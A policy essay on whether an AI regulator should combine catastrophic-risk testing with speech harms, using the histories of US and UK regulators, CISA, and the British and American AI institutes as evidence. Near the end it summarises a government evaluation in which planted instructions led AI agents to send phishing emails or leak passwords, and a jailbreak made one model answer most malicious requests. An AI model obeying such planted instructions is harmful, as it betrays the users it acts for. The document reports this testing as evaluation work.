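Both arrangements had problems. Separation kept other work from crowding out revenue collection, but the collectors then struggled to coordinate with the offshore staff. This hurt revenue collection most, according to a review of Carrigan's 2017 book by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which Carrigan co-directs. Leasing and safety staff worked closely together, and safety became a lower priority when politicians and the public wanted more oil. Congress nearly abolished the Service a little over a decade after its creation, according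 to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. After a 1995 law encouraged deepwater drilling, revenue from new leases helped secure the Service's future.

Carrigan blames this pressure more than the agency's structure, but the two are hard to separate. According to the GW reviewer, the pressure worked largely because the people overseeing safety sat so close to the people selling leases.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would break the Minerals Management Service into three. A revenue office opened that October, and separate bureaus for safety and leasing followed a year later.

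Carrigan doubts that revenue collection had much to do with the spill, since the two divisions had so little contact. But a scandal in the revenue division still affected how people saw the rest of the agency. In 2008 government investigators had reported that revenue staff accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies. Carrigan thinks such findings helped to persuade almost everyone that the whole agency was too close to the industry. Evaluators in a combined AI agency would run a similar risk even if they had their own unit, because the public would know them by the agency's name.

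Carrigan warns in a later article that separating missions inside an agency, or ranking one above another, can lead to neglected goals or coordination failures. This warning applies to ring-fencing, which the worked example assumed had no drawbacks. The Service's experience suggests that a strong internal wall can remove much of the benefit of shared knowledge. Ring-fencing only money and posts is safer than also stopping people from talking to each other.

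Splitting an agency does not remove the need to coordinate. The GW reviewer describes a costly cycle in which governments join agencies to improve coordination, split them after one goal suffers, and may join them again when coordination fails. In the mathematical model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), competing missions harm a joined agency, but it can still outperform two separate ones if their tasks need coordination. In AI, filtering out weapons instructions best meets that condition.

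### Nuclear safety and nuclear promotion

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that its safety programmes were too weak, and in 1974 Congress split it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The split did not guarantee safety, though one accident cannot show whether the old commission would have done worse.

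Japan made a similar change after the March 2011 Fukushima meltdown. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and critics said this had made the agency reluctant to challenge the industry. By August the government had announced that it would merge the agency with an advisory safety commission and move the new body to the environment ministry, as Carrigan recounts in the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in 2012.

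The argument for these splits is that an official who has to get reactors built has a reason to go easy on inspections. A content moderator has no comparable reason to want a dangerous AI model released, so the nuclear cases are more relevant to the separate question of whether a ministry that tries to attract AI investment should also run the testing of AI models.

The aftermath of a reform like Japan's is also weak evidence of what the reform did. Nuclear disasters are rare, so several quiet years would probably follow whether or not the government reorganised anything. Governments also tend to change the rules, leadership and structure at the same time. Carrigan points out that politicians may reorganise because they think structure caused the disaster, or just because it is a workable way to calm the public.

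### Consumer protection in American banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors were also responsible for protecting consumers, a job critics said they had neglected in favour of their core work. The crisis led Congress to move that job to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the president appoints its director, and the Fed's board cannot review its rules or budget.

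Congress also considered taking bank supervision away from the Fed, but left it there. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, had argued that examining banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in emergencies. Critics replied that the Fed might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes. Congress settled for a new vice chair responsible for supervision, a way to raise the standing of a neglected job without moving it. An AI agency could do the same by giving evaluation its own deputy head.

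In 2017 Congress overturned the new bureau's rule on arbitration, and some members wanted to abolish the bureau, according to the Cato Institute. President Trump's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, then slowed its work. These attacks targeted consumer protection rather than the Fed's bank examiners. Separation is supposed to limit political exposure in this way. It is less clear that separation helped consumer protection, which might have been harder to attack as one of the Fed's responsibilities.

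None of the agencies discussed here decided what people could say. A fight over arbitration clauses is a weak guide to a fight over censorship, which far more voters would follow and take personally. The banking case suggests that separation would help evaluators, but it probably understates the trouble moderators would face.

### Britain's financial regulator before the crisis

Critics in the United States said the supervisors had neglected consumers, while critics in Britain said the Financial Services Authority had neglected the stability of banks. Until April 2013, the Authority was responsible for both conduct regulation, which protected customers from unfair treatment, and prudential regulation, which checked that banks had enough capital and cash to survive losses.

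This is the nearest match to the two AI jobs. Neither side of the authority existed to promote the banks, though politicians pressed it to go easy on them. Conduct work produced many small cases, including 2.7 million complaints to firms about mis-selling in 2014 alone (Hamblin, *NAO publishes mis-selling report*, 2016). Stability work, like catastrophic risk evaluation, dealt with rare disasters and left little visible evidence when it succeeded.

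The Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to stop it collapsing. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) examined the authority's own part. One team, and in some cases the same individuals, had supervised both the bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. From 2004 to 2008 the authority made a campaign called Treating Customers Fairly a key priority and assumed that risks to stability were less pressing. Its front-line teams never developed enough skill in judging capital, cash reserves and trading risk.

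The Financial Services Authority assigned supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland to the authority's retail unit because the bank had many ordinary customers. The supervision team had very few people to examine the bank's investment banking business, where some of the most dangerous problems were. In April 2007 a planning panel decided that the bank's risk management was not a high priority for the next review. That year the bank took part in the disastrous takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

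Joining the jobs also distorted supervisors' view of the bank. They judged its managers largely by how well the managers engaged with current priorities, including fair treatment of customers. The bank's commitment to its customers also somewhat reassured supervisors about its culture, when the more important question was whether the bank had become overconfident. Similarly, a combined AI agency might trust a company too much on weapons risks because the company removes abusive images quickly.

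It is less certain how much of the failure came from combining the jobs. A press release quoted by Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS* said the authority had been "too focused on conduct regulation at the time". The report itself says only that the combination risked diverting attention. It also attributes the failure to weak international capital rules, a mistaken belief that markets were stable, and political pressure for "light touch" regulation. In 2005 the authority's chairman assured Tony Blair, then prime minister, that it used only a fraction of the resources American regulators applied to similar banks.

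Better rules might have prevented the takeover without any reorganisation. The authority's reviewers estimated that the bank's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Later international rules require such a bank to hold at least 9.5% in normal conditions or face limits on its dividends. According to the report, the bank could not have launched its bid under those rules. The American bank Lehman Brothers failed despite having separate regulators. According to a congressman whom Carrigan quotes, neither the New York Fed nor the securities regulator stopped it from hiding its debts.

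The authority's attention to customers didn't produce good results for them either. Banks paid £22.2 billion in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015 for mis-selling payment protection insurance, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). This insurance was meant to cover borrowers' repayments if they lost their income, and many of the sales took place while the authority was responsible for conduct. Like Carrigan's mixed agencies, it did poorly at both jobs, so favoring conduct over stability doesn't fully explain its failures. The authority had too few people supervising large banks and relied too heavily on the banks' own assurances.

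### What the British split achieved

The UK government split the Financial Services Authority partly because it thought the authority's remit was too wide for it to focus on stability. In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a subsidiary of the Bank of England, became responsible for the stability of about 1,700 banks, insurers and other large firms. The Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for the conduct of 26,000 firms. That number later grew to about 72,000, mostly because the regulator took on consumer credit, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation redress and advice 2014* (2015). The law requires the two regulators to coordinate, and the stability regulator can veto the conduct regulator's actions in certain circumstances.

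The best early evidence comes from *Regulating financial services* (2014), which Britain's National Audit Office published a year after the split. Supervisors told the auditors that the change had given each job a clearer focus and greater depth, and had encouraged earlier and more decisive action. This supports the case for separation, but the supervisors were describing their own work, and both regulators had changed their methods as well as their structure.

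The two regulators expected to spend £664 million in their first year, 24% more than the old authority had spent in its last. They attributed most of the increase to new methods, extra front-line staff and replacement computer systems, and some to the cost of running two organisations. Separation alone therefore accounts for less than the full 24%. Firms that needed approval from both regulators also waited an average of three weeks longer.

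Coordination worked reasonably well at first, partly because many staff already knew each other. Some of them worried that it would weaken as colleagues from the old authority left. The stability regulator also said it was unsure what data the two could share. Sharing data would be harder for separate AI institutions because evaluators have to keep so much secret.

Separation did not solve the problem of expertise either. At the stability regulator, 26% of the people who resigned in 2013 were high performers. At the conduct regulator, about a third of staff had worked there or at its predecessor for less than two years. Some supervisors at the stability regulator also said they were less motivated because senior managers now made more of the decisions. Virologists who joined an independent testing institute might leave for similar reasons, as well as for the higher salaries at AI companies.

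Hamblin reported that three years after the split, the conduct regulator still lacked good evidence that it was reducing mis-selling. Mis-selling accounted for 59% of complaints to financial firms in 2014, up from 25% in 2010, but many complaints concerned old sales. A separate moderation agency could likewise count its cases easily without knowing whether its work was helping.

The effect on stability is even harder to judge. The old authority began reforming its supervision of banks in 2007 and 2008, well before the split, and stricter international capital rules arrived afterwards, so any improvement in the safety of British banks could owe more to those changes than to the split. In 2011 the authority's chairman made a narrower claim for separation, that a regulator responsible only for stability would stay focused on it even when everyone else thought the risks were low. This claim is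 plausible, and it is the part of the British case most relevant to AI, where years may pass without a catastrophe while disputes about speech arise every day.

Britain separated the two jobs only for firms under the stability regulator, which then had to deal with two bodies. The conduct regulator still handled both jobs for about 23,000 smaller firms. AI regulation could follow a similar pattern, since only a few companies build models powerful enough to need testing for catastrophic risks. An independent evaluator could concentrate on those companies, while a speech regulator dealt with the thousands of platforms and smaller developers whose products don't raise that concern.

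## A cybersecurity agency that took on misinformation

The history of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the nearest thing to a test of whether handling misinformation exposes an agency to political attack, because CISA, unlike Britain's financial regulators, had to deal with rumours about an election. CISA protects federal computer networks and helps the operators of power grids, chemical plants and financial networks protect theirs. From 2018 it also forwarded complaints about false election posts to social media companies. Since January 2025 it has lost about a third of its staff, and the White House has twice asked Congress for deep cuts to its budget, accusing it of censorship both times. It is much less clear that the speech work caused the losses.

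### From voting machines to rumours

Congress created CISA in November 2018, mostly by renaming and strengthening an existing branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which sets out Republican chairman Ted Cruz's case against the agency.

Election security was part of CISA's technical work from the start. Russia had targeted election systems in 21 states in 2016, and the government responded by designating those systems as critical infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Election systems feared to be vulnerable as Trump administration cuts workers*. CISA's specialists helped states find weaknesses in voting machines and voter registration systems. According to CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources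 say*, the agency's leaders soon realised that Russia and China were also spreading false stories to weaken trust in elections.

A DHS task force on foreign influence started work in May 2018, before CISA formally existed. FCW (2018) reported that it had ten members that autumn. CISA described the task force on a web page, CISA's *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force*, as a "switchboard" that passed election officials' concerns to platforms and the police. In one exchange, a Maryland official emailed CISA a few tweets about postal voting. Brian Scully, who led the task force, forwarded them to Twitter, which later replied that it had acted on the tweets because they broke its rules.

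CISA's emails to platforms carried a disclaimer that the agency made no recommendation and would not reward or punish a company for its decision, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022). The platforms then applied their own rules. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Scully acknowledged in a lawsuit that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them.

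CISA never set a rule or removed a post, so it did less than a moderator does. Still, the people who wrote those tweets could fairly ask what authority a cybersecurity agency had over them. The committee found no such authority in the 2018 act and reported that neither DHS nor CISA could name another source. Officials also told the committee that they did not separate foreign posts from American ones, despite the task force's name. The critics therefore had a reasonable complaint about legitimacy, whether or not "censorship" was the right word.

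The work also spread to new subjects. In January 2021 CISA replaced the task force with a team that dealt with all kinds of false information, and the team later published a toolkit about Covid-19. This was mission drift, though it happened inside one small unit.

### A small programme that ended early

The new team had 15 people, some of them part-time. CISA had about 3,400 staff in early 2025, so the team was less than half a percent of the agency. Brandon Wales, a former executive director, told Congress in January 2025 that the work had cost under $2 million at the last count, out of a budget of about $3 billion.

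These figures leave out the agency's partners. CISA interns came up with the idea for the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by researchers at Stanford University. The partnership sent platforms more than 600 reports about posts in the two months before the 2020 election, by the Senate committee's count. Critics can fairly say that CISA influenced speech more than its spending on this work suggests.

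There is little sign that this work crowded out the technical mission, although the multitask model might lead one to expect it. In 2024 the department's inspector general gave CISA generally high marks for protecting election systems, and officials in 13 states largely praised its help, according to CyberScoop's *OIG audit calls for more clarity from CISA, DHS on disinformation mission*. The arrangement may have hurt the speech work more. Sources inside the agency told CNN in 2024 that fear of seeming partisan had held back its response to election falsehoods that Americans were spreading.

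Accounts differ on when CISA stopped flagging posts. The Supreme Court, which in 2024 dismissed a lawsuit over such contacts with platforms for lack of standing, put the date at mid-2022. A CISA spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *CISA moves away from trying to influence content moderation decisions* that the agency had not offered the service for the 2022 elections. The inspector general found that CISA stopped working with platforms on disinformation after those elections. By all three accounts, flagging ended more than two years before the cuts began. CISA kept a website that corrected election rumours and continued to train local officials.

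### Leave, layoffs and buyouts

Kristi Noem, President Trump's choice for homeland security secretary, told senators at her confirmation hearing that CISA had gone "far off-mission". In early February 2025 DHS put misinformation staff on leave. One of CyberScoop's sources counted eight people, including some who had already moved to other jobs. NPR (2025) reported that the department had also sidelined a team of ten regional election security advisers, so within days the cuts had extended beyond misinformation work.

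On 14 February CISA fired more than 130 probationary workers, about 4% of its staff. The same month its acting director, Bridget Bean, ordered a review of every position related to election security, going back to Trump's first term. Bean also ended funding for a national centre that trained election officials and monitored threats for them.

*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that by April officials were planning to remove about 1,300 people. By August 2026, nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). During a government shutdown in October 2025, the administration also laid off almost everyone in the division that deals with infrastructure companies, foreign governments and universities.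 A federal judge ruled those layoffs invalid in December, and CISA rehired the staff, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### What the White House asked for and what Congress did

In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting $491 million, about 17%, from CISA's budget for 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, budget director Russell Vought wrote to Congress that the offices the White House wanted to close had served as a hub of the "Censorship Industrial Complex". The proposed cut was roughly 245 times what CISA had spent on misinformation.

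The Republican-controlled House spending committee approved a $135 million cut instead, according to CyberScoop's *House committee sets CISA budget cut at $135M, not Trump’s $495M*. In January 2026 congressional negotiators agreed on a $2.6 billion budget, about $300 million below the existing level, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). They also told CISA to keep the staff Congress was paying for and continue its election security work, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) describes. Trump signed the homeland security spending law on 30 April, after a 76-day partial shutdown over immigration enforcement.

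That same month the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $707 million for 2027, and repeated the charge that the agency had been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems. CISA had already shut several of the programmes this charge referred to. The size of the proposed cut is uncertain, because the budget's appendix showed a reduction of only about $360 million, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. In June a House subcommittee took up a Republican bill that would give CISA $2.4 billion, which Democrats called a cut of $250 million, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

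So CISA still had defenders in Congress, including Republicans, and they limited the cuts to its budget but did much less to prevent the loss of staff. More than a third of the workforce had already gone by January 2026, when negotiators agreed on the funding figure, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*. The administration had been able to fire staff and offer buyouts without a smaller budget. This is a serious problem for ring-fencing, because reserved posts do little good if the executive can empty them.

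### The technical work that shrank

Election security lost the most. CISA had run hundreds of training programmes for election officials and produced detailed security assessments of their offices, according to Votebeat's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025). DHS froze the assessments in early 2025. ProPublica found that DHS eventually fired or transferred every CISA employee who specialised in elections. That November, CISA was largely absent from elections in several states where it would normally have helped officials respond to bomb threats and other unexpected events, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

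The losses also affected work unrelated to elections. Axios reported that CISA had less capacity for threat hunting, which means searching for intruders already inside a network. DHS reportedly moved some of the agency's staff to immigration work. In October 2025 the government stopped subsidising a centre through which state and local governments share warnings about cyberattacks, and many members left because they could not afford the fees. David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware, also left CISA.

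It is harder to say how much protection the country lost. CISA's acting director told Congress that the agency had triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025 and supported over 4,000 victims. A former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people it was "undoubtedly doing less". Both may be right, since an agency can keep responding to incidents while it cuts back on searching for threats. In August 2026, Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. A month later they introduced a bill that would make CISA assess whether it still has the staff it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

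CISA is now trying to rebuild. In September, about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace a quarter of the people who left, but would not have the same experience.

### Did the speech work cause the losses?

One explanation is that a tiny speech programme endangered a large security mission. The agency had unanimous support in 2018. Republicans in Congress later turned its contacts with platforms into a lasting scandal, and in June 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published a report called *The Weaponization of CISA*. Some of these critics supported the agency's technical work but distrusted it because of the speech work. A group of Republican senators, in a letter from Senator Marshall's office, urged CISA to concentrate on a Chinese hacking group instead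 of "censoring lawful speech". Trump's officials also gave the speech work as the reason for the cuts, and they removed the misinformation staff first. As with the Minerals Management Service, people judged the whole agency by what one part of it had done.

The rival explanation is that Trump punished CISA for contradicting his claims about the 2020 election, and would have done so even if CISA had had no speech programme. The order of events supports this. In November 2020 Trump fired Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, who had publicly rejected claims of massive fraud. CyberScoop traces the collapse of bipartisan support for CISA to the firing, and the attacks on the agency's disinformation work came later. CISA's experts had also given the White House research that disproved many claims that the election was hacked.

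Offices that worked on elections but had no role in policing posts are a better test, and they lost a far larger share of their staff than CISA did. The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which guards against political influence over investigations, shrank from 36 people to two, ProPublica found. Nearly all of the roughly 30 career lawyers in the department's voting section resigned or moved. Trump has also appointed about two dozen people to jobs that could affect elections, and ten of them worked to reverse the 2020 result. DHS rejects this account of its motives. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the changes at CISA were a response to a "ballooning budget" and to "electioneering".

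The administration has also made the free-speech charge against programmes with a very different purpose. Security Management reported that the administration's 2027 budget said officials had taken a grant programme for preventing terrorism and school shootings and "weaponized" it against Americans exercising their First Amendment rights. An agency may therefore face the accusation even if it avoids contact with platforms.

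None of this shows that Trump would have cut CISA's threat hunters over the 2020 election. The Justice Department's lawyers could obstruct prosecutions and lawsuits in ways that a network engineer could not. Ending the flagging in 2022 failed to protect the agency, but that also settles little, because the change would not have mattered to a president with a grievance about 2020 or to a critic who sincerely believed that CISA had censored people and gone unpunished.

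The two explanations also overlap, because CISA's rebuttals of fraud claims were partly misinformation work. In 2020 the agency forwarded other people's posts to platforms, published corrections on its own "Rumor Control" website, and examined whether anyone had hacked the vote. Only the forwarding resembles content moderation. An agency with no speech programme would still have had to examine the hacking claims, and its director would still have had to report an answer that Trump did not want. Moving the misinformation team elsewhere in 2018 would probably not have saved Krebs's job.

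General government cuts explain some of the losses too. The administration let CISA's staff take its government-wide resignation offer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave*. The probationary workers who lost their jobs in February 2025 account for about an eighth of the total loss. The White House also wants states to take over more infrastructure protection, which would have put some of CISA's programmes at risk anyway. But austerity does not explain why Congress cut CISA's budget in a law that gave most of DHS slightly more money than the year before, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*.

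Nobody can divide the 1,000 departures among these causes, because the published totals combine layoffs with buyouts and early retirements. CISA's election specialists would most likely have lost their jobs even without the contacts with platforms. Those contacts probably did more harm to the rest of the agency. They gave the White House a public argument for cutting it and made it harder for Republicans who valued its technical work to defend it. This is some evidence for keeping speech work separate from security work, but it is much weaker than it would seem from the timing alone, with mass departures following a speech programme.

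### How an AI agency would differ

An agency that tests AI models does not judge whether a president won an election, which removes the most personal motive for attacking it. It could still make powerful enemies, for example by finding that a model from a company close to the government is dangerous. Keeping it separate from content moderation would not protect it from that kind of dispute, just as being separate did not protect the Public Integrity Section.

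However, AI testing has already faced the charge of censorship. The Senate Commerce Committee warned Congress against letting the American AI testing institute curtail speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms". It based the warning largely on Biden-era federal guidance and definitions, which extended "red-teaming", or adversarial testing, from technical weaknesses to discriminatory outputs and listed misinformation among the risks for companies to manage. Testers drew the accusation without having to flag any posts. Even the milder arrangement, in which one body studies both speech harms and weapons risks, carries some political risk.

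A combined AI agency that enforced speech rules would be far more exposed than CISA was, because it would need many more than 15 people for the work and would make decisions that CISA left to platforms. But a legislature could give it clear legal authority, published rules and a way for users to appeal, all of which CISA lacked. Those would address the more reasonable complaints about CISA, though not the ones that came from anger over the 2020 election.

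Similar cuts could also do more damage to a smaller agency. CISA still had more than 2,000 people after losing a third of its staff, but a testing institute with 100 staff that lost the same share might have nobody left who understood virology. To guard against this, a legislature would have to limit the executive's power to dismiss evaluators and reserve money for them. It would also need to settle the agency's role in speech at the start, because CISA still faced consequences for its contacts with platforms years after it had ended them.

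## The British and American AI testing institutes

CISA came under attack after it took on speech work. Britain and the United States have tried roughly the reverse with the bodies that test AI models. Britain narrowed its institute's remit in February 2025. Four months later the United States renamed its institute, which had never worked on speech, and told it to concentrate on security. By late 2026 the British institute was working much as before, but the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

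### What Britain took out

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), set out four areas for the British institute to test first. One was abilities that attackers could exploit, including persuasion and large-scale disinformation as well as weapons and hacking. Another was AI's effect on society, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The other two were weaknesses in models' safeguards and loss of human control. The institute would not declare any model safe.

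Ministers also suggested that the institute might use incident reports to study social harms after a model's release, and help set up a way for the public to report harm. Either role would have brought it a steady flow of complaints, which resembles a moderator's work more than virology tests do.

| Subject | 2023 remit | February 2025 remit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
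| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | Not named, though research continued |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Cybercrime in general terms | Yes, with a new team |

Peter Kyle, the minister who made the change, argued in a letter to Parliament's science committee that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that models had clearly become more capable in areas relevant to national security. He also defended the change on grounds of legitimacy, saying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination".

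This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out all research on bias. Testers could report that a model rates identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name, and leave ministers or courts to decide whether that is acceptable. They would still have to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to report, and people disagree about both. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack involves fewer such choices.

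Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with a remit that put biased answers among the first things to test, unless the remit always covered more than the institute worked on. The results Kyle described in Munich fit this explanation, since they concerned models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, and their safeguards, which testers had evaded in every model. If that explanation is right, the change mostly withdrew a promise to study bias and ended little existing research on it.

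### Where the line fell

The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle said reports of AI-made child abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online, had quadrupled in a year. He also described thieves who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call. The team researches how to prevent such crimes and does not take down images or close accounts.

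The government kept subjects that the criminal law already covers, such as fraud, and dropped those on which voters disagree, such as bias. Fraud and bias both consist largely of words and pictures, so the division was not between harms that involve content and harms that involve weapons. The government's choice is a sensible way to limit political exposure, but it leaves out some harms because they are controversial, even though controversy does not show how serious a harm is.

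For bias, Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and to his department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither is an obvious replacement for tests of the most advanced models. In his letter, Kyle did not promise such tests, set a budget for them or say who would run them, and it remains unclear whether anyone in the department took over the work. To get access to the models, a bias team elsewhere in the ministry would also have had to build its own relationships with the companies that make them, as the institute had done.

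### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was worried about this gap. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting these harms could turn the public against the technology. In a longer statement quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty and called quick action on criminal misuse "laudable". He also wanted the government to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

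Another public body could do much of this work. Investigating a biased system depends more on knowledge of discrimination law and of the organisation using the software than on skill at testing unreleased models. The case for giving the work to the institute is strongest when the bias is in the advanced models themselves, because the institute can examine them before release.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told The Independent that if the government stopped looking at the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about that data instead. A subject remains political after a public institution drops it, because companies still have to decide how their models answer contested questions, and they do so with less outside scrutiny.

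Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the dangers of using AI in defence. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. The UK government had announced one such partnership, with Anthropic, alongside the institute's new name. According to the government, Anthropic agreed to explore how its models could improve public services, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the institute.

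A government that hopes to run its services on a company's models has some reason to want those models to pass their tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Separating evaluation from content moderation does not address this conflict.

### The British institute since the change

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the institute reported having two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). A year later, Kyle called it the largest government team in the world dedicated to understanding AI's capabilities and risks. Its wide remit evidently did not stop it from recruiting.

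The institute now has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies about $80 million. A single budget figure cannot show whether the renaming helped. Companies still decide whether to let the institute test their unreleased models. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer releases them for download. The government would share those results with allies but not the public.

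The institute has also continued its research on political persuasion, so the new remit did not exclude all work on speech. Such research could still annoy politicians, especially if it found that one party's supporters were easier to persuade, but so far it seems to have done the institute no harm.

### An institute accused of work it did not do

The American institute had much less to give up, because its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handled bias and misinformation elsewhere. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in March 2025 that many people in Washington wrongly believed the institute was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it. He blamed the confusion on the Biden administration's broad use of the term "AI safety".

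At the time, the institute's survival was in doubt. The White House personnel office had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. Almost everyone at the institute was on probation, so firing them all would have destroyed it. The office later clarified that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone, and the institute avoided mass firings.

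Ball argued that the government needed to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The institute already had talented staff and agreements to test models before release, and if the government closed it, it would have to build the same thing again. The institute also had no power to regulate, which removed most of Ball's usual worries about government bodies.

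Ball's evidence that the broad label had hurt the institute was partly impressionistic, since he named nobody who had turned against it for this reason. Still, the Senate Commerce Committee had used similarly weak evidence to accuse AI testers of threatening free speech. If Ball is right, a separate unit may not protect evaluators while they share a parent agency and a label with people who study bias.

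Ball hoped the institute would later take on wider testing, such as creating tests that a hospital could use to choose software for updating patients' records. A reader commented that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and that existing regulators should commission tests for their own industries. Ball's plan would not involve regulating speech, but it could still draw staff away from catastrophic risks, because hospitals would notice a missing test for their software much sooner than anyone would notice a missing test for pathogens.

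### The first American renaming

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that the government had imposed "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He gave no example of the institute censoring anything. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to enforce national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

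The centre kept its core work. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to make voluntary testing agreements with companies. It needed companies' consent because President Trump, within hours of taking office, had repealed a Biden order requiring them to share safety data with the government, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts. Lutnick's list did not include loss of human control, which Kyle had kept in the British remit.

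Lutnick also gave the centre several jobs unrelated to catastrophe. It would be the industry's main contact in government, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties create a more direct conflict of interest than bias research would have, because an official who defends a company's products against European rules may find it awkward to call those products dangerous.

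Another new task was to look for "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. This brought political speech into the centre's work for the first time.

### Scoring models against the Party line

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. Most of it was ordinary capability and security testing. In one simulation, testers planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would encounter them while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94%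 of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.

Alongside these results, NIST listed the political finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

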